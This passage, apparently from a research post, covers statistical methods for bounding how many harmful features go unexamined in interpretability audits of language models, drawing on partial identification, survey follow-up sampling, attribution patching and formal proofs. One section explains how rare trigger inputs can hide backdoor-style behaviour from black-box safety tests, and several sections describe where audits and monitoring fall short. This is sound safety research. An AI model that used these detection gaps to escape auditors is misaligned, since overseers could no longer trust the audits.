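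Examining more features narrows the bounds, but only slowly. If auditors examined another 10,000 and found them all harmless, the upper bound would fall only from 80.04% to 70.04%. To get it below 1%, they would have to examine more than 99,000 of the 100,000 features. They may also run out of features they can read. In the version of the example where 15,000 features have no latent, the upper bound can't fall below 15.04%. The total number of features in a real model is also unknown. If it were a million, the same audit would give bounds of 0.004% and 98.004%.

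An absence claim has no support until the auditors have examined every feature. Suppose they examined 99,999 of 100,000 features and found nothing harmful. At most 0.001% of the features could then be harmful, which nearly settles the prevalence claim, but the last feature could still be harmful, and the absence claim would then be false.

These bounds are also too wide to show whether the harmful share rose or fell between checkpoints. Suppose the first audit finds 40 harmful features among 20,000, and an audit of a later checkpoint finds 400 among 20,000. The bounds for the later checkpoint are 0.4% and 80.4%, so the harmful share could have risen by 80 points or fallen by nearly 80.

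The share of harmful features can reach the upper bound of 80.04% only if the auditors examined every harmless feature in the model and just 1 in 2,000 of the harmful ones. Hardly anyone would believe that, so even a cautious assumption can rule out most of the interval.

### Narrowing the bounds

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the usual procedure, which is to start from the data alone, add assumptions step by step, and report how each step changes the bounds.

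The simplest assumption is a cap. If unexamined features are harmful at most ten times as often as examined ones, q is at most 2%, and the upper bound is

0.04% + 0.8 × 2% = 1.64%

The cap of ten is hard to justify. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) uses a similar cap, on the difference between the seen and unseen averages, and measures its size against the difference that random selection would be likely to produce. If the auditors had chosen features at random, the typical difference would be about 0.035 percentage points. The cap of ten allows 1.8 points, about 50 times as much. That is large by this standard, but auditors don't choose features at random. In the invented comparison by effort, the features that took hours to interpret were harmful six times as often as examined features in general, so a cap of ten may leave little margin.

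#### Using the reasons for missing data

*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) narrowed the bounds on HIV prevalence in rural Malawi by looking at why test results were missing. A long-running survey had offered free HIV tests to about 4,000 people in 2004, 2006 and 2008. In 2008, 43% of those still alive had no result. An earlier analysis by Arpino, De Cao and Peracchi treated all missing results alike, and could only place prevalence in the southern region in 2008 between 8.2% and 52.9%.

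Jiang and Ding divided the missing results into two classes. Refusals, hospital stays and a leftover category, "other", could easily be related to HIV, so they made no assumption about those people. They assumed that people who had moved, were temporarily away, or had lost or unknown results were infected as often as everyone else of the same sex in the same region. Leaving this second class out then doesn't change the prevalence, and the worst-case bounds for the remaining people apply to everyone:

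h ÷ (1 − s) ≤ prevalence ≤ (h + r) ÷ (1 − s)

Here h is the share of people who tested positive, r is the share missing for reasons that may be related to HIV, and s is the share missing for unrelated reasons. In 2008, r was 11.5% and s was 31.8%. The width therefore falls from r + s, or about 43 points, to r ÷ (1 − s), or about 17.

They narrowed the bounds further by using the fact that HIV infection is permanent. Someone who tested negative in 2008 must have been negative in 2006, and someone who tested positive in 2004 must still have been positive in 2006. Compared with the earlier method, the bounds narrowed most for women in the north in 2006, from 4.7%–23.7% to 5.8%–6.7%, and least for men in the south in 2004, from 4.5%–17.2% to 5.4%–12.9%.

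The permanence of HIV also allows a partial test of the assumptions, because wrong ones can produce a lower bound above the upper bound. This didn't happen in Malawi, but that doesn't prove the assumptions. Jiang and Ding acknowledged that temporary absence might be related to HIV, so they recalculated the bounds for women in 2004, adding one reason at a time to the class treated as unrelated to HIV. They found a meaningful improvement even when "moved" was the only reason in that class.

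Auditors could also narrow the bounds on the share of harmful features if they recorded why they left each feature unexamined. Suppose they pick 40,000 of the 100,000 features by lottery, try to interpret them all, and succeed with 20,000, of which 40 are harmful. The lottery excluded the other 60,000 for a reason unrelated to harm, but the 20,000 that the auditors failed to interpret may be hard to interpret for a reason related to it. The bounds become 40/40,000 and 20,040/40,000, or 0.1% and 50.1%. If the auditors also assume that at most 2% of the features they failed to interpret are harmful, the upper bound falls to 1.1%. They can't rely on permanence, as HIV researchers can, because training can remove a harmful feature as well as add one.

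#### Limits on the chance of being examined

*Interval estimation of population means* (Aronow and Lee, 2013) instead puts limits on each unit's chance of selection, and demonstrates the method on needles collected by a syringe testing programme in New Haven, Connecticut.

Suppose every feature had between a 5% and a 50% chance of being examined. Each examined feature then stands for somewhere between 2 and 20 features. The estimated harmful share is highest if each harmful feature stands for 20 and each harmless one for 2:

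(40 × 20) ÷ (40 × 20 + 19,960 × 2) ≈ 1.96%

Reversing the weights gives the lowest estimate, about 0.02%. That is less than the 0.04% the auditors have already found, because the calculation ignores the known total of 100,000 features. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) shows how to tighten such intervals with known facts about the population, such as a survey's response rate. In this example, requiring the weights to add up to 100,000 limits the number of harmful features to between 80 and 800, or 0.08% to 0.8%.

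The result depends heavily on the 5%. In model B, 1% of the features are harmful, which is outside the interval because the audit examined only 4% of the harmful ones. Like weighting, the method can't cover features with no latent.

#### A cheap score for every feature

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, studied customers who don't leave a rating. A company often still has a transcript of the customer's conversation, and a language model can use it to guess how satisfied the customer was. Among customers with the same true satisfaction, the guess must be unrelated to whether they left a rating, but it doesn't have to be accurate. In tests based on real customer-service conversations, adding such guesses made the bounds about 89% narrower.

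Suppose, similarly, that an automated score flags 80% of the harmful features that auditors examined and 1% of the harmless ones. If those rates also hold among the unexamined features and the score flags 1.79% of them, then

0.8q + 0.01 × (1 − q) = 0.0179

which gives q = 1%, a single number instead of a range. But if the score catches unexamined harmful features only half as often, q is about 2%. The assumption would also fail if auditors used the score, or a label closely related to it, to decide which latents to open. And a score based on latents can't cover features that have none.

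#### What each assumption contributes

| Assumption about the invented audit | Lowest harmful share | Highest harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 80.04% |
| A lottery decided which 60,000 features the auditors never tried | 0.1% | 50.1% |
| Unexamined features are harmful at most ten times as often | 0.04% | 1.64% |
| The same lottery, and at most 2% of the features that defeated the auditors are harmful | 0.1% | 1.1% |
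| Every feature had a 5% to 50% chance of examination | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Features are missing completely at random | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The last row gives an exact answer because it rests on the strongest assumption. The more an analyst assumes, the less believable the conclusion becomes, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

Some of these assumptions fail when auditors find nothing harmful. If q, the harmful share of the unexamined features, is assumed to be at most ten times the harmful share of the examined ones, then finding nothing would imply that no feature is harmful, because ten times zero is zero. Limits on selection chances have the same fault, since the audit found no harmful features to give extra weight to. A cap on the difference between the two shares still allows for harmful features that the audit missed. If q may exceed the examined share by up to 1.8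 percentage points, an audit that examined 20% of the features and found nothing harmful still allows up to 1.44% of all features to be harmful.

### Limiting influence instead of counting features

Auditors may not need to know how many unexamined features are harmful if they can show that the unexamined part hardly affects what the model does. To test this, they can run the model with only the examined latents, leaving out the reconstruction error and every other latent, and compare its behaviour with the original model's. Replacement loss uses a similar substitution, but it keeps all the latents and measures how well the model predicts ordinary text.

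Suppose the auditors remove everything they did not examine, test the model on 10,000 prompts, and find that its decision to comply or refuse changes on 30 of them. On the other 9,970, the examined features are enough to produce the decision. This result doesn't depend on having a list of the unexamined features or on how the auditors chose which features to examine. However, it limits only the combined effect of everything they removed. If one unexamined feature pushes towards a harmful answer and another pushes equally hard towards refusal, removing both changes nothing, although the first could outweigh the second on a different prompt.

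The limit also applies only to the prompts tested. If the auditors drew them at random from a log of real use and none of the 10,000 decisions changed, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of prompts from the same source would show a change. If the model receives a billion prompts a day, up to about 300,000 of them could still show a change.

Rare triggers are even harder to detect. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers two models that differ only on trigger inputs, which make up a share ε of the test distribution. If there are at most 1/(6ε) tests, the chance that none contains a trigger is at least 5/6. In that case, no analysis of the answers can tell the models apart. If one prompt per million contains a trigger, this applies to tests of up to about 167,000 prompts. Removing the unexamined part doesn't help if the trigger's features stay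 inactive throughout the test.

#### Guarantees for similar inputs

Formal verification can extend a bound from one input to a whole set of similar ones. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for the error of SAEs and transcoders when a sentence is reworded. At each layer, they took a continuous region around the activations that the reworded sentences produced and bounded the largest error in any entry of the activation. An attack that searches for bad cases gives a lower bound on this error, and a verifier proves an upper bound.

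In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the dictionaries are less faithful there. Training one SAE to account for the verifier's bound cut the proven limit by about 90%. Even so, the verifier could guarantee for only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active latents that they would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. The model itself may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

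These guarantees cover one layer at a time, because verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model. They also limit the size of the error but not its effect on the answer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers similar guarantees for attention, such as a proof that the same tokens receive the most attention under every small change in a given set.

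### Proofs that cover every input

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved limits on very small models' performance that hold over all possible inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

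Checking every input would prove how accurate a model is, but this is infeasible for a large model. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on how the models work. One model they studied pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. They assumed that anything their explanation left out took whatever values would hurt accuracy most. Manski's bounds use the same reasoning, but for numbers of features instead of influence.

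| Proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check simpler inputs that stand in for the rest | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use much more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one trick for combining parts | 34.9% | 2 million |

The trick in the last row deals with a common source of looseness, which is taking the worst case for each part of a model separately. Suppose one part adds y to the correct answer's score and another subtracts y, where y can be 0 or 10. Their total contribution is always 0. A proof that treats the parts separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, and concludes that the total could be −10. Using the same y for both parts removes the error.

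Unexplained structure causes the same problem on a larger scale, because a proof must allow for small unexplained parts combining in the worst possible way. In these models, a single pattern accounts for nearly all of the table that determines attention, and is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the table is a product of several smaller ones. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became useless.

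The worst-case error can grow quickly with depth. Suppose each layer adds an error of at most 1 and can at most double any error it receives. After ten layers, the total error could be as large as 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023, even if the actual errors mostly cancel.

Progress since then has been limited. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build such a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of latents for many layers, so researchers don't have to write each proof by hand. For a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the guarantees were informative within a single feedforward layer but not for the whole model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check exact claims about small circuits over a stated set of inputs, but doesn't cover whole language models.

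The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported work on compact proofs but thinks that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. It prefers to estimate the effect of the unexplained part instead of assuming the worst. For the models that pick the largest number, this gave figures much closer to the true accuracy, though without a guarantee. In 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reported that a method of this kind beat random testing on wide networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder, and of the three described in ARC's *AlgZoo*, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters, ARC's researchers fully understand the smallest but not the largest.

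ARC's approach is to presume that the unexplained parts don't combine to cancel the explained ones unless someone has found a reason to think they do. This resembles assuming that data are missing at random, and it has the same weakness in a safety audit, where the worry is that the unexplained part contains something unusual.

### Are such wide bounds any use?

Statisticians had considered worst-case bounds long before 1989. In 1954, Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of missing answers in a critique of the Kinsey report on men's sexual behaviour. Cochran later played the idea down because the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Jiang and Ding report that Rubin shared this view. They add that the extremes are often unrealistic because they require all the missing values to be 1 or all to be 0.

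Manski replies that wide bounds are an honest report of what the data show, and that people who disagree about the assumptions can still agree on the bounds. He thinks researchers are under pressure to give exact answers, and that the assumption that data are missing at random is rarely believable outside an ideal randomized experiment. He thinks researchers should start with the bounds and add only the assumptions they can justify.

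Cochran's complaint applies strongly to audits, because the width of the bounds depends on how much data is missing and not on how rare the outcome is. In Malawi, a health ministry could still learn something about a common disease from bounds 17 points wide. In the invented audit, the width is 400 times the harmful share among examined features, so no developer could base a release decision on the bounds alone. But Manski is right that the bounds show where the confidence comes from. An auditor who reports 0.2% for all features is relying on an assumption for nearly all of that precision.

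Manski also discusses how to decide when only bounds are available. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible result is best. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have been.

Suppose holding a model back is worth 0, and releasing it is worth 10 minus 10 for each percentage point of features that are harmful. With the bounds of 0.04% and 1.64%, release is worth between −6.4 and 9.6. Under maximin, the developer should hold the model back, since 0 is better than −6.4. Under minimax regret, the developer should release it, because the largest possible regret is 6.4 from releasing and 9.6 from holding back. With no assumptions, release could be worth as little as −790.4, and the developer should hold the model back under both rules.

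If the developer can release the model to only some users, minimax regret recommends a mixture. The share of users to exclude is

largest regret from release ÷ (largest regret from release + largest regret from holding back)

which is 6.4/16, or 40%, under the cap of ten, and nearly 99% with no assumptions. This supports a staged release only if harm grows in proportion to the number of users. If one user could cause a catastrophe, excluding 40% of them would not reduce the worst case by 40%. The rules also compare only possibilities that somebody has listed, so a kind of harm that nobody has thought of doesn't enter the calculation.

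## What would a random sample of the unexamined features show?

Worst-case bounds are wide because auditors know nothing about the features they left out. Auditors can learn something about those features by picking some at random and studying them thoroughly. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed this method for postal surveys in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946). The surveyor mails a questionnaire to everyone in the sample, then sends interviewers to a random subsample of the people who don't reply. Interviews cost far more than mailed questionnaires, but a few are enough because each person interviewed represents several who didn't reply.

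The US Census Bureau has used this method on a very large scale. According to NORC, an American survey research organization, the bureau mailed questionnaires for its American Community Survey in the first month, and in the second it telephoned the households that hadn't answered. It then drew a subsample of the households that still hadn't answered.

### Following up 3,000 features

In the invented audit, 80,000 of the model's 100,000 features are unexamined. Suppose the auditors draw 3,000 of these by lottery and spend four hours on each. This takes 12,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work, compared with 160 years for all 80,000. Each sampled feature stands for about 26.7 unexamined ones, so

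estimated harmful features in the model = 40 + 26.7 × harmful features in the sample

This is enough to tell apart models A and B, which gave identical results in the original audit. Model A has 260 unexamined harmful features, so the sample would contain about 10 of them. Model B has 960, so the sample would contain about 36. Finding 36 would give an estimate of 1,000 harmful features in the whole model, with a 95% confidence interval from about 700 to 1,400.

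Choosing the unexamined features at random matters as much as the extra effort of examining them. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, compared ways of following up businesses that don't answer the US Economic Census. They warn that staff who pursue every nonrespondent may concentrate on "quick wins", who resemble those who have already answered, so the response rate rises without much reduction in bias. They think this is more common in surveys with interviewers than in postal or online ones. Auditors told only to raise coverage could easily do the same by choosing whichever latent looks easiest to label next.

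Thompson and colleagues sort the nonrespondents by size and take, for example, every tenth one, so that the subsample includes firms of all sizes. They assume that staff will follow up with all the largest firms, because a single firm can account for much of an industry's total. Auditors could similarly sort the unexamined features by how often they are active and take every 27th, while also studying every feature known to strongly affect the model's answers.

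Sometimes a business outside the subsample answers late. An unbiased estimate would ignore its answer, because the subsample already represents it. But survey managers find this "extremely distasteful", so Thompson and colleagues include late answers and accept a small bias. Auditors may have the same problem if someone happens to find a harmful feature outside the sample. They should report it, but they shouldn't add it to the sample's total before multiplying by 26.7, because that would count one harmful feature as about 27.

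### When the sample contains nothing harmful

Now suppose that none of the 3,000 features is harmful. The best estimate for the unexamined part is zero, but the true share could be small and the auditors lucky. If a share q of the unexamined features is harmful, the chance of drawing n features without a harmful one is about (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q that brings this chance down to 5%:

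(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can be 95% confident only that the complication rate is no higher than 3%.

For a sample of 3,000 features, the upper bound is 0.1%, or 80 of the 80,000 unexamined features. With the 40 harmful features already found, the whole model has between 40 and 120, or 0.04% to 0.12%. Without the follow-up sample, the upper bound was 80.04%.

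Some statisticians object to relying on such limits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when a sample contains no events, analysts should use a prior distribution to combine it with what they already know. Priors intended to be neutral can give different limits. For the 3,000 features, a prior that treats all values of q as equally likely gives a 95% limit of about 80 harmful features, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 51.

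According to the same paper, a cautious upper limit can lead to a worse decision later. Suppose a developer has to choose between two models. A follow-up of 300 features in the first found none harmful, so the upper limit is 1%. A follow-up of 3,000 features in the second found 15 harmful, so the limit is about 0.77%. A developer who compares the limits would choose the second model. But if all values of q were equally likely beforehand, the expected harmful share is about 0.33% in the first and 0.53% in the second. A developer worried mainly about the worst case might still prefer the lower limit, but should know that the first model's limit is higher only because its sample was smaller.

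### Harmful features that auditors miss or can't read

The rule of three assumes that auditors recognize every harmful feature they study. If they recognize only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes

q ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

At a detection rate of 60%, the limit on harmful features in the unexamined part rises from 80 to about 133, and at 20% it rises to 400. The 40 harmful features found in the original examination need the same correction, which would give about 67 at a rate of 60%. The detection rate in that examination was probably lower, because the auditors spent less time on each feature. Auditors can estimate their detection rate by testing themselves on models with planted problems, but an average can hide a kind of feature they never recognize. The detection rate for that kind is zero, so the sample gives no limit on how many of them there are.

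Some features may also remain unreadable after four hours of work. Suppose this happens to 900 of the 3,000, and none of the other 2,100 is harmful. Then about 30% of the unexamined features are unreadable, and worst-case bounds apply to those features again. The upper limit on the number of harmful features rises from 80 to about 25,000, allowing for sampling error in the 30% figure.

An assumption about the unreadable features would reduce this limit, but the result would depend more on the assumption than on the 2,100 features the auditors could read. Thompson and colleagues assume that data are missing at random when part of their subsample still doesn't answer. The same assumption here would give a limit of 3/2,100, or about 114 features. If the auditors assumed instead that at most 2% of the unreadable features are harmful, the limit would be about 600.

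It may therefore be better to study fewer features for longer. In the same 12,000 hours, auditors could spend 24 hours on each of 500 features. If they could read all 500 and none was harmful, the limit would be 480, with no assumption about unreadable features. If 25 of the 500 stayed unreadable, the limit would be about 5,500, still far below 25,000. This works only if extra time makes features readable, and for some features it may not.

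### The chance of finding a single feature

A follow-up sample is much less useful for showing that none of the unexamined features is harmful. If exactly one of the 80,000 unexamined features is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 has a 3.75% chance of containing it. For a 95% chance, the auditors would have to sample 76,000.

| Features sampled, none found harmful | Harmful features that could remain, at 95% confidence | Chance of drawing a single harmful feature |
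|---|---|---|
| 300 | up to 793 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | up to 78 | 3.75% |
| 30,000 | up to 6 | 37.5% |
| 76,000 | 0 | 95% |

(The middle column is slightly lower than the rule of three gives, because auditors don't draw the same feature twice.)

With a detection rate of 60%, the chance of finding the single feature in a sample of 3,000 falls to 2.25%. Studying all 80,000 features would raise that chance to only 60%.

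The odds of finding a dangerous behaviour improve if it depends on many features. If it uses ten of the 80,000, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 32% chance of containing at least one, and the auditors could then trace its connections to the others. A 32% chance is still too low to support a claim that the behaviour is absent.

Random sampling also requires a list of features to draw from. If 15,000 of the 80,000 features have no latent, they can't be drawn, and the 3,000 sampled features represent only the other 65,000. The limit is then 65 harmful features among those 65,000, plus however many there are among the 15,000.

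### Testing every component at once

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, but researchers can list all its neurons and attention heads. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in AtP\*, used such a list to put an upper bound on the size of the effects that a quick search could have missed. This is probably the closest published method to a follow-up sample of a model's internals.

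Researchers measure the effects with activation patching. For example, given the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:", a model outputs "Spain". Researchers replace one neuron's activation with its value from a similar prompt about Beijing, run the rest of the model, and measure how much less likely "Spain" becomes. This takes a separate run for each neuron at each token, or 2.7 billion runs for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

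Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the answer is to each activation:

estimated effect = change in the activation × slope of the answer's score at the original activation

A straight line can be a bad approximation where a function levels off, as attention weights do near 0 and 1. If the input to an S-shaped (logistic) function drops from 6 to −2, the output falls from 0.998 to 0.119. Because the slope at 6 is so small, a straight-line estimate of the drop is only 0.02. The estimate can also be far off when large effects nearly cancel. If a component raises a score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its total effect is 1. Estimating the indirect part as −9.9, an error of 10%, would reduce the total to 0.1.

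AtP* is an improved version of attribution patching. It recalculates the attention weights exactly and repeats the estimate with the slopes through one layer at a time set to zero, so that opposing effects are less likely to cancel. It can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical check:

- rank the components by their AtP* estimates and set aside the top 1,024, which are few enough to measure individually;
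- choose a random subset of the rest, giving each component the same small chance p of inclusion, and patch the whole subset at once;
- repeat this many times, and for each component compare the average effect of subsets that include it with the average of those that don't;
- find the smallest effect size θ for which the data reject, for every component, the hypothesis that its effect is θ or more.

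The last step uses a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. The test statistic is

t = (θ − |difference between the averages|) ÷ standard error

Suppose two components have differences of 0.02 and 0.05, each with a standard error of 0.03. With many subsets, the 95% upper limits are about 0.07 and 0.10. The bound for the pair is 0.10, because ruling out *any* missed effect above θ requires ruling one out in both components. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the largest p-value across all components.

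With p at 1% and 1,000 subsets, a given component has about a 0.004% chance of appearing in no subset. A random sample of 3,000 of the 80,000 features has a 96.25% chance of leaving out any given feature. Patching many components in each run makes it possible to look for a single important one.

But the largest difference due to chance also grows with the number of components. Among a million components with no effect, chance alone would give some a difference of about five standard errors, so the bound would be over six standard errors even if the search had missed nothing. Halving the bound takes about four times as many subsets.

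#### The additivity assumption

The comparison gives a component's own effect only if effects add up, so that patching a subset changes the answer by the sum of its components' individual effects. Kramár and colleagues show that if pairs of components interact, then on average

measured effect = true effect + p × (sum of the component's interactions with all the others)

Suppose a component has an effect of 0.5, and each of 1,000 others would reduce it by 0.03 if patched at the same time. The interactions sum to −30, so with p at 1%, the component appears to have an effect of only 0.2 (0.5 − 0.01 × 30), and the test could give a bound that is too low. A smaller p reduces this error, but then fewer subsets contain each component.

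The test also assumes that the effects of the subsets roughly follow a bell curve without much skew. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to be true when they checked, but they suggest that the bootstrap, a slower method, may be more reliable. The assumption is a concern for a safety audit because a harmful component that acts on very few prompts would produce this skew.

#### Results on Pythia-12B

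Kramár and colleagues tried the check on the language model Pythia-12B and calculated bounds at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. They had also measured the components' true effects, so they could see whether the bounds were reasonable. On a single pair of prompts, they found fairly early in the check the largest effect that AtP* had missed. On a set of prompt pairs where AtP* had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling as they patched more subsets. The check on this set also took much less compute than measuring the top 1,024 components on every pair.

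These sets of prompts were small and simple. One had 120 pairs that varied six names in a fixed sentence, and another had 100 pairs that tested whether the model wrote "a" or "an". The bound applies to each component's effect averaged over such a set. A component with an effect of 5 on one of 120 pairs and no effect on the rest has an average effect of 0.04. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded to a single name.

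The bound also covers only one component at a time, and a feature is usually spread over many neurons. If no neuron outside the top 1,024 has an effect above 0.01, then 10,000 neurons that carry one feature could still have a combined effect of up to 100, assuming their effects add up. Researchers could apply the check to latents instead of neurons and treat the reconstruction error as one more component. This would directly measure how much the error matters on the chosen prompts, but not how many features it contains.

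### When the cheap estimates are wrong

The random subsets still give a valid bound even if the AtP* ranking is poor. An important component outside the top 1,024 makes the bound larger. A larger bound is less useful to the auditors, so they would like to know where the AtP* estimates fail.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error in attribution patching to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. Earlier corrections, including AtP*, used only the curvature near the patched component. In three models, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

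They measure the network's curvature with one extra backward pass and use it to score each estimate:

reliability score = |curvature correction| ÷ |original estimate|

If the original estimate is 2 and the correction is −1.8, the score is 0.9 and the true effect is probably close to 0.2. A test on Pythia-410M flagged components with a score above 0.3 and compared them with those whose relative error was over 50%. The flags caught 89% of these unreliable estimates, but they covered 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were correct. For every 1,000 components, about 400 are flagged, 144 of them correctly, and about 18 unreliable estimates are missed.

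Zhang and Wang also prove bounds on the error of a single estimate and of a sum of estimates. Both bounds apply to one input at a time and to components patched separately. They depend on how quickly the curvature changes during the patch, which Zhang and Wang could only estimate from a few points. With those estimates, the bound on the remaining error held in 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma 2 2B, so in practice it is a useful approximation rather than a guarantee.

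A paper from October 2026 comes closer to Hansen and Hurwitz's method. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used a small representative sample to correct estimates they had not checked. For each layer of Gemma 2 9B that they studied, with 14,336 neurons, they had a budget of 256 exact measurements:

- they sorted the neurons by estimated effect, divided them into eight equal groups, and measured eight neurons from each;
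- they took the median error of those 64 estimates and added it to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron;
- they spent the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimated effects.

When the researchers learned the correction from a representative sample of neurons, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they spent the same computing time entirely on the largest estimates. Learning the correction from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on two of the three Gemma tasks. The neurons that looked most important were a poor guide to the rest, even though the researchers had measured those neurons exactly. An auditor who extends findings from the most striking latents to the unexamined ones takes the same risk, usually without exact measurements that could reveal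 the mistake.

A second experiment had a similar problem because the researchers again chose the components with large estimates. They measured errors on some prompts and used them to correct each component's average effect on other prompts. The correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% on a task about completing facts, but increased it by 52% on another task, with the model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers attribute the increase to selection bias.

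This paper's guarantee covers the typical error on one prompt. With 64 sampled neurons, there is at least a 95% chance that the sample's median error lies between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of all the errors. That is enough for a useful correction, but it does not bound the largest effect the estimates missed.

### Stopping early and following suspicions

Auditors usually look at results while they are still sampling. They may check after every hundred features, stop when the limit looks good enough, or spend more time on features that seem suspicious. Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid when auditors work this way. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) adapts methods that remain valid in these cases.

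The method applies to any score between 0 and 1 that researchers obtain by intervening on a model. They first declare which inputs and which interventions the claim is about, and then estimate the average score over both. Instead of a single interval, they calculate a confidence sequence, which has a 95% chance of containing the true average at *every* sample size at once. A simple version extends on each side of the estimate by

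√(ln(2/δₙ) ÷ 2n), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 ÷ (π²n²)

After 2,000 measurements, the interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.03 for the corresponding interval at a fixed sample size. This is far too wide for rare harms. If none of 3,000 followed-up features were harmful, the harmful share could still be as high as 5.8%, or about 4,600 features.

A better version uses an imaginary gambler. For each possible average m, the gambler starts with $1 and bets that the true average is something else. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditors can reject any m for which the gambler reaches $20. In the follow-up sample, betting as heavily as Asiaee allows would multiply the gambler's money by 1 + m/2 for each harmless feature. After 3,000 harmless features, the total would pass $20 for every m above about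 0.2%. The limit is then about 160 harmful features, twice the rule of three's limit, but the auditors can check the results as often as they like and stop whenever they want.

Auditors can also sample suspicious features more heavily, as long as they record each feature's chance of being drawn. Suppose 1% of the unexamined features have labels related to monitoring. The auditors draw 70% of the sample from the whole list and 30% from this group alone, so the group makes up 30.7% of all draws. To correct for this, they give each sampled feature in the group a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.03, and each of the others a weight of about 1.43. This works like weighting by recorded traits, except that the auditors set the chances themselves and so don't have to estimate them.

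Asiaee found that such targeting was better for finding failures than for confirming that a model does well. In one test on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, targeting roughly doubled the number of measurements needed to certify a simplified version of the network, from 64 to 131.

The choice of interventions can matter more than the sample size. That simplified network kept half of the units in one layer, and the test swapped some of their values between two images. The original and simplified networks agreed about 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

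Asiaee also tested groups of attention heads in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Copying the activations of 13 heads from a normal run into a run on an altered sentence restored about 97.2% of the normal behaviour on average. Establishing that the average was at least 95% took 357 measurements. After 2,000 measurements, the lower limit on the average was 96.6%. That is still consistent with the heads restoring nothing on up to 3.4% of the sentences.

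## How wrong could the assumptions be before the verdict changes?

A follow-up sample takes a lot of resources and can't include features that have no latent, so most verdicts on a whole model will still rest partly on an untested assumption about the unexamined features. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the verdict depends on that assumption. The analyst replaces the assumption with a range of alternatives, repeats the calculation for each, and looks for the tipping point, the smallest departure from the original assumption that would overturn the verdict.

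### The tipping point of the invented audit

Suppose a developer will release the model only if it has at most 500 harmful features. If the 80,000 unexamined features are harmful as often as the 20,000 examined ones, of which 40 were harmful, the total is 200 and the model passes. It fails once the unexamined part contains more than 460 harmful features, which is a rate of

(500 − 40) ÷ 80,000 = 0.575%

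or 2.9 times the examined rate. The verdict would survive if unexamined features were harmful twice as often as examined ones, but not if they were harmful three times as often. The tipping point depends heavily on the developer's limit.

| Harmful features allowed | Unexamined rate at the tipping point | Multiple of the examined rate | Share of harmful features the audit would have examined |
|---|---|---|---|
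| 200 | 0.2% | 1.0 | 20% |
| 300 | 0.325% | 1.6 | 13% |
| 500 | 0.575% | 2.9 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 6.0 | 4% |

Anyone who finds the earlier cap of ten times the examined rate believable can't rely on any of these verdicts.

A detection rate below 100% lowers the tipping point. If the audit detects only 60% of harmful features, the 40 it found imply about 67 in the examined part. The unexamined part can then contain only 433 more, and the verdict fails if the rate of harmful features there reaches 1.6 times the corrected rate in the examined part.

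### Two ways to write down the assumption

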